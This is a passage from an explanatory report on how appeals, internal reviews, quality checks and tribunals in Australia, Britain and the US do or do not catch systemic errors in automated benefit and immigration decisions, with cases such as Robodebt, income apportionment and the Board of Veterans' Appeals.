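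The success rate of PIP appeals fell from 76% in 2019–20 to 65% in 2025–26. The cause could be better decisions, or it could be the drop in requests for review, if the people who gave up had stronger cases than those who persisted.

### Noticing that cases share a flaw

One appeal can be enough to expose a repeated error, but the number of appeals depends on how many people the error affects as well as how readily they complain. Robodebt was so large that even an appeal rate of one in 2,000 produced about 400 cases. A coding mistake in 1% of an agency's 100,000 decisions would affect only 1,000 people. At the Robodebt rate, the expected number of appeals would be 0.5, and there would be a 61% chance that nobody appeals.

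Even when cases arrive, a reviewer has to realise that they are connected. If 400 reviews over four years had gone at random to 100 tribunal members, each member would have heard one a year on average. In any given year, a member would have had a 37% chance of hearing none, 37% of hearing exactly one and 26% of hearing two or more. Over all four years, about 91% of members would have heard at least two, but typically many months apart. According to Carney, Robodebt made up only about 1% of the first-tier tribunal's social security work, so members would have heard dozens of unrelated cases in between.

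The tribunal as a whole was receiving about two Robodebt cases a week, enough for anyone collecting them to notice a pattern. The department was well placed to collect them because it was a party to every case. According to The New Daily, the department's head of appeals, Elizabeth Bundy, told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions a year for each employee.

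A random check of files can find a flaw even if nobody complains. If 1% of files have a flaw, the chance that 300 randomly chosen files are all free of it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a check of 300 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one flawed file, whether the agency has 10,000 files or 10 million. As a rule of thumb, the number of files needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the flaw's frequency, which means about 60 files for a flaw in 5% of cases and 3,000 for one in 0.1%.

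Checkers must also recognise the flaw. If they overlook it half the time, the 95% falls to 78%. If their instructions contain the same mistake as the software, it falls to zero. An official who checked Robodebt files against the department's own averaging rule would have passed them all.

One case is enough to reveal that a system has no legal basis or lacks safeguards, if the claimant or the reviewer asks which law authorises it or whether anybody tested it for bias. But the appeal statistics may give them no reason to ask, because if every output is accurate, a tribunal that checks only the outputs will overturn none of them. The campaigner in *Bridges* could challenge facial recognition because he knew the police were using it, whereas people selected by a risk score may not know that it exists.

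### Disparities that no single appellant can see

Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 7% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% threshold for ruling out luck, an investigator needs the records of about 2,200 honest claimants from each group. The standard formula adds up the variability in the two groups, divides by the square of the gap between them and multiplies by 7.85, a constant that follows from the 80% and the 5%:

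7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

In samples of that size, the score would wrongly flag about 110 people in the first group and 154 in the second. Wider gaps can be detected with smaller samples, so about 240 people per group would be enough if the false alarm rates were 3% and 9%.

A claimant who appeals can offer only her own record. It can show that the score flagged an honest person, but a system with no disparity would also flag some honest people. A handful of complaints would not show whether there was a disparity either. If one in 100 of the wrongly flagged people complained, the 4,400 claimants in the two samples would produce two or three complaints.

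A body that pools complaints from a much larger population could do better, if it also knew something about who complains. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, set out the conditions. The body must first know what share of everyone subject to the system belongs to each group. It then compares that with the group's share of complaints. Suppose a group makes up 20% of claimants and 35% of complaints, so that it appears 1.75 times as often as expected. Its members might suffer more harm, or they might simply be readier to complain. The link between the two is

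over-representation = relative harm × relative readiness to complain,

where both terms on the right compare the group with the average. If the body can be confident that the group makes at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmful decision as the average, then its members suffer harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. Without some limit of that kind, the complaints prove nothing about harm, because a group that was 75% readier to complain would produce the same figures with no disparity at all.

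Dai and colleagues tried their method on reports of vaccine side effects and on mortgage decisions. In both, it identified groups that researchers already knew to be at greater risk, using a fraction of the data that had originally revealed the problem. The method is harder to apply to benefits. People generally know when they feel ill after a vaccination, but a claimant who is asked for bank statements may think it is a routine check and never report it.

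The method misses harm to the people whom administrative burden hurts most. People who struggle with forms and phone calls are less likely to complain about any given harm, and a biased system may well harm them more often. If a group is harmed twice as often as other claimants but is half as likely to complain about each harm, its share of complaints will match its share of claimants.

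## Internal review and the agency's own quality checks

An agency has records of everyone its software has processed, so it can find the people the software has harmed without waiting for complaints. Usually, though, an agency reviews a decision because someone asks it to. Agencies also check samples of their own work, and a study of one such programme in the United States measured whether the checks made any difference.

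### What happens in a review

Suppose the cleaner in the invented housing example earns $900 a month. The agency should ignore the first $100 and reduce her benefit by 30% of the other $800, which is $240, but the faulty program takes off $270. She asks for a review. An official who had no part in the original decision compares her rent and payslips with what the first official entered. Everything matches. The reviewing official reruns the program, which takes off $270 again, and the cleaner gets a letter confirming the result.

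Suppose the first official had also mistyped the cleaner's earnings as $1,900, so that the program took off $570. The second official corrects the entry to $900, and the reduction falls to $270. The cleaner is $300 a month better off and the agency counts a successful review, but she is still $30 short, and a second official has now approved the wrong reduction.

An official who read the statute and did the calculation by hand would find the missing step. Checking against the agency's manual might not reveal it, because the manual and the program can depart from the law in the same way. Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, in ways that neither the public nor the courts can review. Having a different official review the decision protects people against carelessness or a grudge, but that official will get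 the same figure from the same program.

How much a reviewer may reconsider depends on the scheme. *A Different Tale of Judicial Power* (Tomlinson and Thomas, 2019) compares the two largest in Britain. In mandatory reconsideration, the compulsory review of benefit decisions, an official can decide the claim afresh, accept new evidence and telephone the claimant. Administrative review, which has replaced most rights of appeal against immigration decisions since 2014, is narrower. Applicants pay £80 and explain what mistake they think the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has made. According to the Home Office's *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* (2026), a caseworker then considers the grounds they raised, and considers new evidence only in strictly limited circumstances. The caseworker can uphold the refusal, overturn it or send it back to the original decision-maker.

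Applicants can't point out a software error if they don't know what the software did. In 2016 the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, an independent official who monitors the Home Office, recommended that reviewers correct every error in a decision, including those the applicant had missed. Tuckett (2026) reports in *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* that the Home Office responded by telling reviewers to correct any error they came across. It refused to have them reconsider the whole decision in cases from inside the UK, because it feared that people would make vague requests to delay their departure.

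### Deference to the computer

Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer reports instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe two mistakes it can cause. Officials may follow a wrong recommendation, as a reviewer does by accepting the cleaner's $270. They may also overlook a problem because the software did not alert them to it, for example by never opening a file that shows no warning.

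The evidence for automation bias comes mostly from outside government. A 2012 review of 74 studies, in fields such as aviation and healthcare, found the effect fairly consistently. But Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did not find it in three public administration experiments, which they ran in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021 with 2,854 participants. Participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts, and saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a number predicting the teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. Participants were no more likely to follow the number when they thought it came from an algorithm, and in the third experiment, which used civil servants, they were less likely to. The researchers linked that result to a scandal shortly beforehand,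 in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for scrutiny, with nationality as one of its criteria.

Kazim and Tomlinson think the bias could still affect officials who use reliable software every day and have not just lived through a scandal. The Dutch result is also not very reassuring because the experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so participants who relied too heavily on both would have shown no difference. It matters little to someone seeking a review whether the reviewer puts too much trust in the computer or in the colleague who used it. In British disability benefits, Tomlinson and Thomas report concerns that reviewers routinely accept private health contractors' assessments and disregard other evidence, such as a report from the claimant's own doctor.

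One of the Dutch experiments found that participants were more likely to go along with the predicted score when the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan name than when the teacher had a Dutch one. If officials who review fraud scores behave the same way, they will be least likely to correct a score that is unfair to a group they already suspect.

People also rely more on software when they are busy, or when its output is hard to verify. Tomlinson and Thomas record that about 300 officials carried out 1.5 million mandatory reconsiderations between 2013 and 2017. That is about 5,000 each, or five to six every working day for four years, and few officials could have rebuilt a calculation from the statute at that pace.

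Many governments treat a human check as the main safeguard. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and concluded from the research that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green was writing about officials who approve an output when the software produces it. An internal reviewer sees the case later and has a complaint to read, which should help, at least when the claimant has identified the right problem.

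### How often reviews succeed

Internal reviews succeed much less often than appeals. The table's figures for the years up to 2018 come from Tomlinson and Thomas, those for border reviews from 2021 to 2024 come from the Home Office, and the 2026 figure comes from Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*.

| Route | Period | Share decided in the person's favour |
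|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reconsideration | 2013–2018 | 20% |
| Social security appeals | 2013–2018 | 40%, rising to 65% |
| Social security appeals decided at a hearing | January–March 2026 | 60% |
| Immigration appeals | Before administrative review replaced most of them | 49% |
| Administrative review, inside the UK | 2015–16 | 8% |
| Administrative review, inside the UK | 2016–17 | 3.4% |
| Administrative review, at the border | 2015–16 | 22% |
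| Administrative review, at the border | 2016–17 | 6.8% |
| Administrative review, at the border | 2021–2024 | 14% |

The government introduced mandatory reconsideration partly to settle clear mistakes before they reached a tribunal. Appeals then succeeded more often, although they should have succeeded less often if the reviews had already corrected those mistakes. Tomlinson and Thomas conclude that the reviews were not catching the cases a tribunal would allow, although new evidence and people's choices about whether to appeal also affect the success rate.

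The pattern continued in the last three months of 2025, when claimants won 58% of the cases that tribunals decided at a hearing, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly October to December 2025*.

Internal review looks worse in the immigration figures. The Home Office had itself concluded that caseworkers' errors explained about 60% of the appeals it lost. With 49% of appeals succeeding, about 29 in every 100 appeals exposed a caseworking error, which is what administrative review is supposed to correct. In administrative review's first full year, reviewers inside the UK found in the applicant's favour in 8 cases out of 100. The two rates should not match exactly, because the old appeals included types of case that administrative review does not cover. But the Chief Inspector found at the time that reviewers were often junior, temporary and untrained, and that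 they had let wrong refusals of valid applications stand. Ministers had promised to investigate any gap between the two success rates, but Tomlinson and Thomas found that nobody did.

Speed was the main advantage of both schemes, but reviews have become much slower. Benefit reviews once took less than 20 days on average. In May 2026 a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions reported a median of 79 days for PIP, the disability benefit, down from 87. The Home Office promised to complete immigration reviews in 28 days, but in 2024 they took an average of 362. Immigration reviews are still much cheaper than appeals, at £246 each compared with £1,476, and the Home Office estimates that they saved taxpayers £182 million over ten years. Its evaluation did not directly measure the quality of the decisions because the data were too limited.

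A high success rate on review can also be a sign of systemic failure. The British tax authority once hired a private company, Concentrix, to check tax credit claims, and 90% of the people who asked for a reconsideration of its decisions won. The reviews corrected those individual cases, but the success rate suggests that something was wrong with the checks themselves. Both the company and the tax authority treated the rate as routine and did not concentrate on improving the original decisions, so people who never asked for a review did not benefit.

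### What the agency could find out

Internal reviews could reveal systemic failures if reviewers recorded what had gone wrong and somebody compared the records, but in Britain this has often not happened. According to a 2016 inquiry that Tomlinson and Thomas cite, staff who carried out mandatory reconsiderations did not routinely hear when a tribunal overturned their decisions. The Home Office rejected the Chief Inspector's proposal for detailed quarterly reports to its immigration board on the lessons of administrative review. According to an internal note from March 2024, which Tuckett quotes, there was no reliable management information for any of the four kinds of review.

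American agencies have gone further, at least on paper. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises other agencies on procedure, defines quality assurance as an internal way to find and remedy problems both in single decisions and across whole programmes. ACUS first recommended statistical checks in 1973, drawing on Jerry Mashaw's work, and renewed the advice in 2021 after a study by Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray. In *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), which summarises their findings, the three argue that when an agency repeats the same mistake across many cases, individual appeals will leave much of it undetected.

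An agency can review every decision, a random sample, or cases with features that suggest trouble. It can also use stratified sampling, which takes a set number of cases from each category so that reviewers don't miss rare kinds. The agency must also choose a standard for the review, which can be whether the decision would survive an appeal or a more lenient test.

Labeling errors by type can reveal a pattern across corrected cases. Suppose the housing agency reviews 300 random files a month and labels each mistake. Individual slips would be scattered across many labels, while the missing $100 step would produce the same label repeatedly. Case management systems at several American agencies record enough data for this analysis. The Social Security Administration also has a tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error before they go out. It can check every draft,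 which no team of reviewers could do, but it can only find the types of error someone thought to include.

Agencies are also better placed than outsiders to find disparities between groups, because they already hold most of the records they would need. A housing agency doesn't know how many of the people it never checked for fraud were honest, but it could estimate this by checking a random sample of them. An outsider would have to persuade the agency to do so. However, the agency may never have asked claimants which group they belong to.

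### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best test of an agency's own checks comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, a part of the Department of Veterans Affairs that hears disputes about benefits for former soldiers, mostly disability payments. A separate court hears appeals against the Board's decisions. About 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year, a volume that makes statistical checking attractive. People made these decisions, so the study is not direct evidence about software.

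From 1998, a team of full-time lawyers read a random sample of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the court reversed. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the random selection of 5% to 10% of drafts as a natural experiment, since any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions could be attributed to the review. They had data on nearly 600,000 cases, including tens of thousands that had been reviewed, so even a modest effect should have been visible.

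They found no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed against reviewed decisions as often as against the others, and the court sent them back as often.

Over the same period, the Board reported to Congress that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. Ho and Marcus explain the contrast in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR. In the same decisions, the Board's lawyers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did. When the lawyers found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back about three-quarters of the time.

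The three-quarters figure exaggerates the problem, because veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The one-sixth figure is harder to dismiss, since both sets of readers judged the same decisions.

The experiment compares reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones, so it would have missed any general improvement in judges' decisions that the memos produced, because both groups would have improved together. The court's later record makes such an improvement unlikely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that the court had sent back about 80% of the Board decisions appealed over three fiscal years, often because the reasoning was inadequate. Board officials admitted that they had not fully analysed the causes of the most common errors, although they had been collecting random samples for a quarter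 of a century.

### Why agencies miss their own systemic failures

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. Every error the lawyers reported lowered the accuracy rate, which the Board used to defend itself in Congress. David Ames, a co-author who had run the quality review office, complained in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that some of the Board's most talented lawyers were producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

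The incentive is stronger when the failure is systemic. Correcting the cleaner's case costs the housing agency $360 a year, while admitting that the program is wrong costs it $14.4 million for the same year and requires a public explanation. A manager who suspects a systemic failure therefore has a reason to treat each complaint as an individual error.

Agencies can also avoid an unwelcome finding by delaying it. In 2020 the Home Office agreed to evaluate administrative review by the end of that summer. Managers approved repeated extensions, and the department published the evaluation in July 2026. David Bolt, who led the latest inspection as Chief Inspector before Tuckett, warned that such extensions let officials postpone unwelcome recommendations until they no longer matter.

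Even so, many American scholars think better management is the most promising answer to mass error. The legal scholars Charles Sabel and William Simon, prominent advocates of this view, argue that hearings correct one result at a time, while a well-run organisation traces a mistake to its cause and changes the process for everybody. They want courts to put less effort into second-guessing single decisions and more into making sure that agencies have a system for doing this. Citron makes a similar proposal for software, in which investigative quality control would partly replace adversarial hearings.

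The argument fits coded errors well, since a missing $100 step has a single cause and a single fix. Robodebt is a counterexample, because Human Services had evidence before the launch that averaging gave wrong results. Carney's view that only the courts ended the scheme suggests that managers can have all the information they need and still not act on it, if the failure is the policy their ministers want. A supporter of managerial checks could reply that the department was badly managed, but claimants can't choose how well a department is managed.

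*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, recommends combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and internal management. It argues that courts alone cannot fix mass decision-making, but its results also show that an agency's internal checks may exist mainly to reassure Congress. The 2021 ACUS recommendation advises agencies to disclose how their quality checks work and to consider releasing case data without names so that outsiders can test the checks, but agencies are free to ignore it. The Board of Veterans' Appeals accepted some of GAO's criticism, and in December 2024 it adopted written rules for calculating its accuracy rate, which it now calls a "quality assurance rate". It refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, saying this would threaten their independence.

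## Tribunals that rehear decisions

A tribunal member works outside the agency and doesn't have to use its program. An internal reviewer who reran the program would confirm the cleaner's wrong reduction of $270 a month, but a tribunal member can work from the statute and her payslips and order the correct reduction of $240. Carney explains that Australian courts describe the member in a merits review as standing in the shoes of the original official and having to reach the "correct or preferable" decision.

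Social security tribunals decide many cases in short hearings, and asking to see the program would delay the cleaner's result without changing it. The missing step therefore stays in the program unless someone at the agency reads the tribunal member's reasons and asks whether the same error affected other people.

Tribunals can't review some uses of software. Australia's High Court ruled in 1990 that a reviewable decision is generally the final outcome of a process, which excludes most earlier steps. Australia's employment services have long used a statistical formula, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, to sort unemployed people into streams with very different levels of support. People must meet the requirements of their stream to keep their benefit, but they can't ask a tribunal to review the sorting. For the same reason, they can't ask a tribunal to review a risk score that selects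 their claim for a fraud check. Carney would keep these scores outside tribunal review because he thinks they harm a claimant no more than an investigator's choice of which file to open, but he wants regulators to check them for bias. A tribunal is therefore unlikely to discover that a score produces more false alarms for one group than for another.

### What a tribunal needs to pass on a pattern

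If 50 of the 40,000 underpaid claimants appeal, the tribunal needs a way to find similar cases so it can connect them, such as a label on each file for the type of dispute. The Robodebt cases had no such label. Members also need to read each other's reasons. Because members can disagree, some rulings need to carry weight with other members and with the agency. Otherwise the agency can treat the disagreement as permission to keep underpaying people.

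Somebody then has to tell the agency that the problem affects more than one claimant, and the agency has to answer. Carney writes that Australian departments, particularly those responsible for social security, have traditionally dismissed tribunal rulings as inconsistent and treated each one as limited to its own facts. That is harder for a department to do when the head of the tribunal writes to it about a whole class of decisions.

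### The Administrative Review Tribunal

Australia tried to meet these needs when it replaced its old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal publishes anonymised reasons for its most important social security rulings. Carney counts 104 published by the end of July 2025, or about one for every 42 of the 4,358 social security cases the tribunal finalised between its opening and the end of June. A claimant's adviser can therefore read the leading rulings but can't count how often an argument has succeeded. The old tribunal heard second-tier social security cases in public, but the new one hears them in private, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish.

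Disagreements between members can go to the Guidance and Appeals Panel. The President can refer a case to it if the case matters for how agencies make decisions more widely and sending it there would serve justice. The panel then has two or three members, including the President or a deputy. Other members, except judges, must consider its rulings but can still reach a different view. The President can refer a case even if the agency avoids appealing, as the department did during Robodebt, but only if someone at the tribunal has recognised that the case is important.

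Section 193(i) of the tribunal's founding Act also makes it the President's function to inform ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council about systemic issues in the tribunal's cases. The Council, which the same Act revived, monitors how federal administrative law is working. Once the President gives a notice of systemic issue, the minister or agency has three months to tell the Council what it has done or plans to do. The Council can then choose whether to open an inquiry, but it must describe the notices and replies in its annual report. Neither the President nor the Council can order an agency to change its software.

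In a July 2026 conference paper, the first President, the Federal Court judge Emilios Kyrou, described how he uses this power. The Act doesn't define a systemic issue, so Kyrou (2026) defined it as a problem that is common to a number of decisions, harms the people concerned, and comes from an agency repeatedly applying the same policy, practice or reading of the law. The tribunal finalises more than 65,000 cases a year under over 400 federal laws and instruments, so he can't spot every pattern himself. The Act requires the leader of each area of work, such as social security, to report systemic issues to him. He has extended that responsibility to all members and staff, with a protocol that lists examples such as an agency regularly misapplying the law or failing to comply with tribunal orders. Before giving a notice, he writes to the head of the agency and invites comments.

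### Income apportionment

The first notice resulted from an error that predated Robodebt and was usually smaller for each person. Benefit recipients had to report what they earned in each benefit fortnight, but their employers' pay periods often started on a different day. When officials reviewed an old claim and couldn't tell which days somebody had worked, they used income apportionment, which spread the pay evenly over the pay period and assigned each day's share to the fortnight it fell in. Robodebt instead spread up to a year's wages across the benefit fortnights.

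Matthew Chaplin, a student in Victoria, received a benefit in 2014–15 while working casual shifts in a grocery store. His benefit fortnights began on Thursdays and his pay weeks on Mondays. If he earned $350 in a week that straddled two fortnights, apportionment would spread it evenly across the days, assigning $150 to the old fortnight, for Monday to Wednesday, and $200 to the new one. If he had worked only on the Saturday, all $350 would belong in the new fortnight, but his payslips did not record which days he worked.

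Moving income between fortnights can change the total benefit, because the income test ignores small earnings and reduces the payment to zero when earnings are high. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) gives the example of a casual worker whose benefit over four weeks drops from $526.50 to $463.80 after apportionment. The agency would then claim she had been overpaid $62.70.

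Social security law did not allow this, but officials did it from at least 1991 until December 2020, when a new income test began counting wages at the time the employer pays them. The Library reports that the practice could have affected debts of more than 3 million people, worth $4.4 billion. That figure is the value of the debts, not the amount overcharged. According to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, the median affected debt was $330 and the average age of the debts was 19 years.

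Tribunals heard social security cases throughout those three decades, and any member who compared the method with the Act could have questioned it. Agencies became aware of the problem only after questions at a Senate hearing in October 2020 and several tribunal decisions in early 2021. The public learned of it in August 2023, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the method was unlawful. According to Austaxpolicy, a second Ombudsman report that December found that the agencies should have made more progress in identifying and helping the people affected, given how long they had known. The agencies accepted all eight of its recommendations. By then, prosecutors had withdrawn the active criminal cases that relied on apportioned income, but in November 2023 two people were serving custodial sentences after convictions affected by the method.

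Apportionment probably also affected people who had tried to correct a Robodebt. The department recalculated their debts from payslips and bank statements, and the Library thinks many of those recalculations used apportionment. If so, people who sent in evidence against an unlawful calculation had their debts recalculated unlawfully.

### The FTXB case and the first notice

By 2024 the department accepted that apportionment was unlawful, but it still had to decide how to recalculate debts when nobody knew which days a person had worked. The Act counted income in the fortnight in which it was "first earned, derived or received". Chaplin, the department and the tribunal agreed to use his case, under the pseudonym FTXB, to test the meaning of that phrase. The department had originally claimed $911.98 from him, and he had reported his net pay instead of his gross pay. The three readings of the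 phrase would treat the hypothetical $350 as follows.

| Reading | Fortnight in which the $350 counts |
|---|---|
| Chaplin | None, because nobody can establish when he earned it |
| The department | The one in which his employer paid him |
| The tribunal | The one in which he first became legally entitled to it |

Few people with a 19-year-old debt could produce a record of the days they had worked, so Chaplin's reading might have cancelled many of those debts altogether. In August 2024 a panel of three, including Kyrou, rejected both sides' readings and held that the Act did not permit the department's. The tribunal's reading gave Chaplin the same debt as the department's, $806.16. He appealed to the Federal Court, where the department asked the judges to uphold the debt on the department's reading.

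In October 2024 the department's secretary announced that he was pausing undecided cases unless people asked for a decision. When people did ask, officials would apply the department's reading of the Act, which the tribunal had just rejected. The secretary argued that some people urgently needed to resolve a debt and could not go to the tribunal until they had an internal review decision. Officials would tell them about the appeal and warn them that the debt might change.

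On 16 December 2024 the President sent his first notice, *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* (Kyrou, 2024). In it he asked whether an agency should apply the tribunal's reading of a law to later cases unless a court or a further review overturns it. The department was not applying a ruling by a panel that Kyrou had sat on. The same practice, called non-acquiescence, had kept Robodebt going, but this time the department had announced its position publicly, and Kyrou wrote that its officials had acted in good faith. He leaves the room when the Council discusses his notices, to avoid a conflict of interest.

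The Council decided on 31 March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. The department had sent the Council its reply, but a member of the public using the name Frank N Fearless had to make a freedom of information request, *Statement provided to ARC on Systemic Issue*, to see it. He hoped the reply would help explain the Council's refusal. The department released it that June with minor redactions.

In May 2025 the Council chose to write general guidance instead, as the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 19 May 2025* (2025) records. The guidance took another 13 months. The Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) advises that an agency that disagrees with a ruling can appeal, seek a stay (an order suspending the ruling) or pause the other cases it affects. If the agency does none of these, it should apply the ruling to everyone.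 The Council's chair, Margaret Allars, commented that ignoring the decision is not a lawful option. It is less clear whether an agency that only appeals can keep using its own reading in the meantime, as the department had done.

The courts eventually agreed with the department. The Federal Court rejected the tribunal's reading in July 2025, and the High Court unanimously dismissed Chaplin's further appeal on 17 June 2026. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) explains that officials who know when a person received income, but can't establish when they earned it, must count it in the fortnight of receipt. If the department had applied the tribunal's reading to other people in 2024, it would have misapplied the law in their cases. This is a problem for proposals to make tribunal rulings bind agencies in all similar cases, because a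 mistaken ruling would spread as fast as a correct one. Pausing decisions until the courts settle the question avoids both applying a mistaken ruling and ignoring a correct one, but the people affected have to wait.

### What happened to the debts

In November 2024 the agencies had paused debt recovery for 100,360 people, about 16,000 reviews, and the processing of 87,000 debts whose amounts they had not yet determined. They had planned to ask for payslips and recalculate the debts. Instead, in late 2025, Parliament retrospectively made apportionment lawful for 1991 to 2020 and allowed officials to use it for new calculations of old debts. The change excluded Robodebt's averaging of tax data.

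The minister argued that recalculating potentially millions of debts by hand would divert billions of dollars from services and distress the people concerned. The government also claimed that the vast majority of debts officials had already recalculated had not changed significantly. However, the Library reports that officials could recalculate only a minority of the old cases they sampled, and that most of the recalculated debts were lower.

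The department also argued that apportionment was reasonable because it had gone "largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades", but this is poor evidence of fairness. Carney estimated that one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, which suggests that people can leave a seriously flawed method unchallenged, and many would be unlikely to fight over $330.

The government set up a compensation scheme alongside the new law, and after the High Court ruling the department's secretary announced that people could apply for up to $600 for each eligible debt (Lye, 2026). The legislation also provided for a waiver of around 1.2 million small debts that officials had not yet determined. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) calls on the government to contact people who have repaid a debt or are still paying one. The request from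 Legal Aid, which represented Chaplin, is reasonable because people who never noticed the error are unlikely to apply for compensation.

The first notice led to guidance on how agencies should treat future rulings but changed none of these debts. Parliament and the courts settled what people owed. Kyrou had asked only about the agency's response to the tribunal, so even a full inquiry might not have looked at the debts.

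### Tax refunds and the second notice

The second notice, which Kyrou gave in September 2025, deals more directly with automation. The Australian Taxation Office can recover overpaid family benefits from a parent's tax refund. An automated process does this without considering the parent's circumstances, even if the parent has already arranged a repayment plan or a pause in repayments. *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (Kyrou, 2025) reports that the tax office carried out about 185,000 of these transactions in 2023–24 and 156,000 in 2024–25. Many parents told the tribunal that they had been relying on the refund for school or medical costs.

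The Department of Social Services argued that it had made no decision for the tribunal to review, because the tax commissioner had taken the money. The commissioner argued that no law made the deduction reviewable. Charmaine McNair, who lost $4,660 of her 2024 tax refund, applied to the tribunal's social security side, was turned away, and then tried its tax side. The commissioner repaid her in June 2025 and expected her to withdraw. In other cases, such a repayment had ended the dispute without a ruling. McNair refused to withdraw, so that others would not face the same difficulties. *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights 'systemic' issues with automated offsets* (Partis, 2025) reports that in October the tribunal again found it had no power to review the deduction.

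A tribunal registry employee had noticed the pattern across cases and reported it to Kyrou. Kyrou argued that he could give notice of a problem that appeared in the tribunal's cases even if the tribunal could not rule on it, and the tax office did not object. The notice therefore covered a practice that no tribunal order could address.

The tax office replied that the shortcomings were significant and needed urgent attention, and that it had been working on them with other agencies since May 2024. In July 2025, before the notice, it had published instructions on its website on how to request a refund. On 24 November 2025 the Council opened an inquiry whose remit includes automated decision-making, and it proposed to report by the end of September 2026 (Administrative Review Council, *ARC Recovery by the Commissioner of Taxation of Family Assistance Debts Inquiry*). In late July 2026 it was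 still developing recommendations, and a bill before Parliament sought to fix part of the problem (Administrative Review Council, *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026*, 2026). If the tax office had kept taking refunds at the 2024–25 rate, it would have made about 130,000 more deductions in the ten months after the notice.

### British tribunals

In Britain, claimants win most of the social security appeals that tribunals decide at a hearing, so the Department for Work and Pensions has thousands of corrected decisions a year to learn from. But Gráinne McKeever, a scholar of British social security law, judged in 2024 that feedback loops for correcting systemic errors were "virtually non-existent" (quoted in Carney). The earlier evidence on mandatory reconsideration supports her view.

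Carney regards the Australian arrangements as a considerable improvement on this. Even with a similar channel, a British tribunal might struggle to work out who should receive its feedback. Universal Credit relies on earnings figures that employers report to the tax authority. Carney cites research by Victoria Adelmant and Jennifer Raso on how such chains of data leave benefit officials answering for results that they know little about and have no power to correct. An official who learned that a tribunal had rejected a claimant's earnings figure might have to ask the tax authority or the employer to correct it.

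McKeever is also concerned that British social security tribunals are becoming more like courts, as is Brenda Hale, a former president of the UK Supreme Court. A formal tribunal may deter people from applying, leaving it with fewer cases in which to notice a pattern. Carney fears that the new Australian tribunal could also become more like a court, since its Act favours members with legal qualifications.

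### What the Australian model can still miss

Kyrou gave two notices in the tribunal's first 21 months. This could mean that serious problems are rare or that the tribunal is missing them, and it is known to have missed at least one. From April 2022, the automated system that enforces the conditions of unemployment payments unlawfully cancelled some people's payments. Carney records that the tribunal neither detected this nor referred it to anyone.

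Few people apply, which may be part of the explanation. If people challenged the tax deductions as rarely as they challenged Robodebts, 156,000 deductions would lead to about 78 applications a year, enough for an alert registry clerk to notice. At the same rate, a flaw that wrongly cancelled 5,000 people's payments would lead to two or three, scattered among 65,000 other cases. Asking staff to be vigilant therefore helps much more with the deductions than with the cancellations.

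The tribunal could improve its chances of catching systemic failures by labelling cases by the type of calculation in dispute and asking agencies to identify the software behind each decision. Two applications about the same software would then appear together, even if different members heard them a year apart. Members would still have to question the calculation instead of only checking the claimant's evidence, as somebody should have done with apportionment long before 2020.

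Carney points out that even when the tribunal finds a flaw, only the risk of embarrassment pushes the agency to meet the three-month deadline or fix the problem. That pressure works best on an agency that already accepts that something is wrong, as the tax office did. A department defending a policy that its minister wants, as in Robodebt, could reply on time that it planned to do nothing.

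## Courts that decide one case at a time

Australian departments could dismiss a tribunal ruling as one member's opinion. An agency can't do that with a ruling from a country's highest court, whose reading of the law applies to every later case. One judgment can therefore correct thousands of decisions or keep thousands of wrong ones in place. The highest Dutch court for benefit disputes kept wrong decisions in place for eight years, while ruling on about a thousand appeals from parents whose childcare benefit the government had cut to zero.

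### What the judge sees

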